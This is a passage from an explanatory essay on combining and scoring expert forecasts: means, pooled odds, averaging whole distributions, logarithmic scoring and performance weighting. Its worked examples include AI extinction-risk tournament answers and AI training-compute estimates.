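The arithmetic mean is almost exactly a third of the highest answer, so the other two answers barely affect it. But it is the right choice for someone who wants the expected loss and thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-three chance of a billion deaths outweighs everything else in that calculation. This works only if each expert gave the mean of her own distribution. Averaging three medians doesn't give an expected loss, because each expert's mean may be far above her median.

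The geometric mean is a better summary of the typical answer when people are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The median requires fewer assumptions and is not affected by the size of extreme answers, including typing errors. But it can jump when a panel splits into two groups. If five experts say 10^3 and six say 10^8, the median is 10^8, but if two of the six leave, it falls to 10^3.

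### Should analysts pool odds?

Now suppose three experts put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 10% and 60%. The arithmetic mean is about 24%. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 8.4%, but the same calculation for the chance of no disaster gives 70.9%, and the two don't add up to 100%. Pooling the odds avoids this problem:

pooled odds = (odds 1 × odds 2 × odds 3)^(1/3)

The experts' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is about 0.119, which is a probability of about 11%. Averaging the log-odds gives the same result.

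One argument for pooling odds is that it gives more weight than averaging does to very low probabilities, which can reflect knowledge that other forecasters lack. Suppose a fault lies in one of three components. One engineer has checked the first and another has checked the second. Each gives a 1% chance to the component she checked and 49.5% to each of the others. Averaging their probabilities leaves the third component at 49.5%, although together they have nearly ruled out the other two. Logarithmic pooling, which extends pooled odds to more than two outcomes, gives it 78%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a similar example and adds that logarithmic pooling typically does better than averaging on real data.

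Pooling odds also gives the same result whether the analyst combines the experts' answers before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose the three experts who said 1%, 10% and 60% all see evidence that multiplies the odds of disaster by ten. If each expert updates and the analyst then averages their probabilities, the result is 52%. If the analyst averages first and then updates, it is 76%. With pooled odds, it is 54% either way. Statisticians call such a method "externally Bayesian", and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that averaging probabilities lacks this property.

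The main objection is that a single expert can have too much influence. If the first expert lowers her answer from 1% to 1 in a billion, the average barely changes, but the pooled figure falls from 11% to about 0.05%. This makes sense if, like the engineers, she has checked something the others haven't. It makes much less sense if she has no feeling for small probabilities, which may well be true of many people asked about extinction.

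The result of logarithmic pooling can also depend on how the analyst groups the outcomes, even if the grouping didn't affect the respondents' answers. In another example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, one expert gives three outcomes chances of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. Logarithmic pooling gives the first outcome 75%. If the analyst merges the other two outcomes before pooling, the first outcome's chance falls to 68%. Averaging gives it 67.5% in both cases, because the average for an outcome depends only on the probabilities the experts gave to that outcome.

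Pooling odds is probably the better default for a yes-or-no question put to well-informed experts who have different evidence. For expected loss, the arithmetic mean is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to be correct.

### Zeros in the extinction tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how much the method matters with real answers. Its participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, their answers, converted to a risk per year, ranged from about 1 in 8 trillion to 3.2%, more than eleven orders of magnitude.

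| Method, leaving out zeros | Yearly risk of extinction from AI |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.12% |
| Median | 0.013% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% |
| Pooled odds | 0.0055% |

The arithmetic mean is about 22 times the geometric mean. The single highest answer accounts for about a sixth of it. (Pooled odds and the geometric mean agree because the probabilities are so small.)

Including the zeros lowers the arithmetic mean only slightly and moves the median a few places down the list. But a single zero makes the geometric mean and the pooled odds zero, whatever the other participants said. Replacing each zero with 1 in a quadrillion per year reduces the geometric mean to about a third of its value without the zeros, and a smaller replacement would lower it further.

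Leaving the zeros out also skews the results, since six of the seven came from superforecasters, who were already the less worried group. Some of the people who entered zero may have rounded down a very small number instead of claiming that extinction was impossible. A survey can ask anyone who enters zero for the largest probability they would consider too low to matter. If it is too late to ask, the median is the safest summary, because it only requires assuming that the zeros rank below the other answers.

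### Averaging whole forecasts

When experts give whole distributions, an analyst can average them in two ways. She can pick a value, such as 10^30 FLOP, and average the probabilities the experts give to anything below it. Doing this for every value produces a linear opinion pool. Alternatively, she can pick a probability, such as 5%, and average the experts' values at that quantile.

Suppose two experts estimate the compute needed to train an AI surgeon. One gives a median of 10^27 FLOP and the other 10^33, each with a bell curve over the exponent and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Averaging the exponents at each quantile gives a single bell curve centred on 10^30, with a 90% range from about 10^28.4 to 10^31.6, but each expert gave that range less than a 9% chance. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with a hump around each expert's median and a 90% range from about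 10^25.7 to 10^34.3.

Averaging probabilities therefore keeps the disagreement visible. The variances show the same thing:

variance of averaged probabilities = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means

In the example, the variance is 1 + 9 = 10, so the standard deviation is about 3.2 orders of magnitude. Averaging quantiles instead removes the second term, so the standard deviation stays at one order of magnitude.

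Averaging quantiles has another problem for quantities like compute, because the result depends on whether the analyst averages exponents or FLOP. Averaging the two medians in FLOP gives about 5 × 10^32, which is half the higher median because the lower one adds almost nothing. Averaging probabilities gives the same result on either scale.

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that when nobody can check the outcomes, the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles should depend on why the forecasts differ. They recommend averaging probabilities if each forecast describes a different possible future, and averaging quantiles to cancel the noise if the forecasts are noisy versions of the same judgement.

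They tested this with four simulated models of an epidemic. When two models assumed that immunity fades and two assumed that it lasts, averaging probabilities scored better than averaging quantiles for 84% of simulated outcomes for total cases. The quantile average had put much of its probability between the totals that the two assumptions implied. Fading immunity hardly affected the worst week of the epidemic, and the models differed mainly in how fast the disease spread. For that week, averaging quantiles scored better for 54% of outcomes, rising to 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates.

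Tests with real forecasts disagree about whether averaging quantiles or averaging probabilities works better. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) found that averaged quantiles did better for professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared the methods on 49 expert panels. He tested whether the true values fell between the combined quantiles about as often as they should. Averaged quantiles failed this test at the 5% level for 28 of the 49 panels, and averaged probabilities failed it for two. One plausible reason is that economic forecasters look at much the same data, so more of their disagreement is noise.

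Disagreement about an unprecedented AI system looks more like the disagreement about immunity. For example, averaging the exponents of the lowest and highest medians among Cotra's hypotheses about training compute gives 10^34.5 FLOP, which neither hypothesis supports. Analysts should usually average probabilities for such questions, as Grace and colleagues did with their respondents' curves.

Another option is to take the median of the experts' probabilities at each value. This limits the influence of outliers, and *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* reports that it gives better-calibrated results than averaging when experts are independent and well calibrated. But it may hide a minority with very different estimates, so the report should show the individual curves too.

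### Correcting a crowd that guesses low

None of these methods removes an error that everyone shares. Jayles and colleagues tried to correct one by reversing the slope of 0.9 that they had found in logged estimates:

corrected logarithm = median of the logged estimates / 0.9

This turns a group median of 10^8.1 into 10^9.

The 216 students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question twice. Before the second attempt, each student saw 1 to 11 estimates from others in the group. The computer chose these at random in one condition, those closest to the group's median in another, and those closest to the corrected value in a third. The students didn't know how it had chosen them.

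All three conditions made individuals more accurate, because people moved towards the estimates they saw and the answers became less spread out. Showing people random or median estimates improved the group's median only slightly, while showing them estimates near the corrected value improved it substantially more. When the researchers resampled the questions 10,000 times, the group's error fell every time in that last condition, and the improvement was larger than with random estimates in more than 99.8% of the samples. These results show that the gain was reliable but don't measure its size.

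The researchers also tried dividing everyone's logged first estimate by 0.9. This improved the group's median by about as much, but it made individual estimates less accurate. The division widens the spread of the logged answers by 11% and moves estimates that were already too high further from the truth.

The best target may be slightly above the truth, because people move only part of the way towards the estimates they see. In an earlier experiment, Jayles and colleagues secretly inserted false estimates, and moderately exaggerated ones helped groups that had guessed too low. That method required them to know the true answer, whereas the later one requires only a slope measured on similar questions.

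Nobody knows the slope for AI compute. If a panel's median is 10^29 FLOP, correcting it with a slope of 0.9 raises it to 10^32.2, a slope of 0.95 raises it to 10^30.5, and a slope of 1 leaves it unchanged. Even if the slope were known, the corrected value would depend on the unit the panel used.

Choosing which estimates experts see would also give the organiser a lot of influence over the result. If she thought the panel was guessing too low, she could move it towards her own view and then present the answer as the panel's. An AI panel should therefore see all of its members' estimates, or a random selection.

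### Scoring logarithms

The scoring rule determines which mistakes count, so it can change who looks like a good forecaster. Suppose the true answers to two questions are 100 and 1 million. Anna estimates 10,000 and 1.1 million, while Beth estimates 110 and 1.3 million. With absolute error, Anna's total is 109,900 and Beth's is 300,010, so Anna wins despite being wrong by a factor of 100 on the first question. With absolute error in log10, Beth wins because her total is 0.16 and Anna's is 2.04.

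Distributions need a score that covers the whole curve. A common one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of a value of x or less, y is the true value, and the bracketed term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. When the forecast is a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS is the absolute error, so large quantities dominate it too. The CRPS is a "proper" score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they believe.

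*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before applying such a score. One reason is that scores based on the plain difference between forecast and outcome penalise overestimates of growth more than underestimates. For example, if compute grows 5-fold a year for five years, a forecast of 4-fold annual growth is too low by about 2,100 times the starting level, and a forecast of 6.25-fold annual growth is too high by about 6,400 times. The two errors are equal on a logarithmic scale.

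The researchers compared the two approaches using seven models that had forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 places across Europe between March 2021 and December 2022. Scoring on the ordinary scale penalized models most for predicting further growth after a wave had peaked, while scoring on the logarithmic scale penalized them relatively more for missing the start of a new wave, when numbers were still low.

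The models' rankings on individual forecasts were mostly the same on both scales, but their overall rankings changed considerably. A combined forecast from many teams ranked first on both scales. The ILM-EKF model did better on the logarithmic scale for cases because its overestimates were penalized less. The simple baseline model did worse on that scale, partly because it often gave substantial probability to zero cases, which makes a forecast extremely wide in ratio terms.

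Scorers must also decide how to handle zeros, which have no logarithm. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count before taking logarithms. When they added 0.001 instead, the smallest places had the most influence on the overall result. The organiser of an AI forecasting tournament should announce the added number in advance, because it determines the penalty for forecasting zero deaths when one occurs.

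She should also take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, because taking the logarithm of a finished CRPS rewards overconfidence. In one simulated example, forecasters whose true uncertainty had a standard deviation of 1 could improve their expected score by reporting 0.9.

Public health officials may care most about the places with the most cases, so scoring logarithms isn't always better. The researchers recommend it alongside ordinary scores. The same advice suits forecasts of harm from AI, because log error doesn't reflect how many lives would be lost through a mistake.

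### Weighting experts by performance

Once analysts have scores, they can give better forecasters more weight. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes the best-known method, the "classical model". Besides the questions of interest, experts answer about ten calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the true answers to these calibration questions or will soon learn them. For each question, experts give their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, which divide the possible values into six intervals.

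If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in those intervals 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the time. The analyst compares these shares, p, with the observed shares, s, over N questions:

statistic = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large. If three of ten true answers fall below her 5% points, three fall above her 95% points and one falls in each of the four intervals between, her score is about 0.01. A colleague whose four middle intervals contain two, three, three and two of the true answers scores about 0.82.

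The method multiplies this score by an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's probability is compared with a background distribution. The product is the expert's weight, except that experts below a chosen accuracy get no weight. The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Accuracy scores on a panel usually differ by several orders of magnitude and information scores by less than a factor of three, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving very narrow ranges.

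The background can be uniform, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal width, or log-uniform, which gives equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio. Cooke advises using the log-uniform background when reasoning about orders of magnitude. Suppose the background runs from 10^24 to 10^34 FLOP, and one expert's 90% range is 10^25 to 10^27 while another's is 10^31 to 10^33. Both ranges span two orders of magnitude, so they are equally informative relative to a log-uniform background. With a uniform background, the first expert looks about seven times as informative because her numbers are smaller.

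Performance weighting beat equal weighting on the combined measure of accuracy and information in 53 of 58 studies. That comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which favours performance weighting, but the method also did better when tested on separate questions. Much of the benefit seems to come from narrower ranges. Performance weighting was more informative than equal weighting in 56 studies and more accurate in 45.

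The differences between experts are large enough to matter. According to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, only 140 of 530 experts passed the accuracy test at the 5% level. But ten questions can reveal only large differences, so the weights shouldn't be used to choose between two experts with similar records.

Cooke criticises the CRPS for letting narrow ranges compensate for inaccuracy. Suppose the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one forecaster spreads her probability evenly from 0 to 0.7 and another spreads hers evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, the first range misses 30% of the true values and the second misses 60%, but both forecasters have the same expected CRPS. Anyone choosing experts to estimate rare disasters should therefore check separately how often their ranges contain the truth.

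### When the answer comes too late

Questions about an AI surgeon or human extinction will resolve too late to help anyone choose experts now, if they resolve at all. Cooke's method uses calibration questions because his panels had the same problem. For AI, these could cover the training compute of the next large model, the length of tasks AI systems can complete a year from now, or next year's reported cybercrime losses. Several of the true values should be orders of magnitude apart, because doing well on questions with a narrow range of plausible answers doesn't show that someone can handle questions with a wide range.

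These questions can show whether an expert's ranges are too narrow and whether she keeps up with the field. They are weaker evidence about who is right over the long run, because someone good at extending compute trends may not be good at judging what surgery requires.

Ten questions about AI may also provide less evidence than they appear to. The accuracy test assumes that errors are independent, but faster progress than expected could make many forecasts too low at once. If all ten true values fall above an expert's medians, with five in the first interval above the median, four in the next and one above her 95% point, she scores about 0.02, even though her only mistake may have been about the overall pace of progress. Questions from several years would be a fairer test.

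Until there is evidence that people who do well on short-range questions also do well on long-range ones, organisers should use the short-range questions mainly to identify people whose ranges are far too narrow. For the long-range questions, they could publish the equally weighted estimate beside the performance-weighted one. If the two estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, readers will know that the answer depends on which forecasters they trust.
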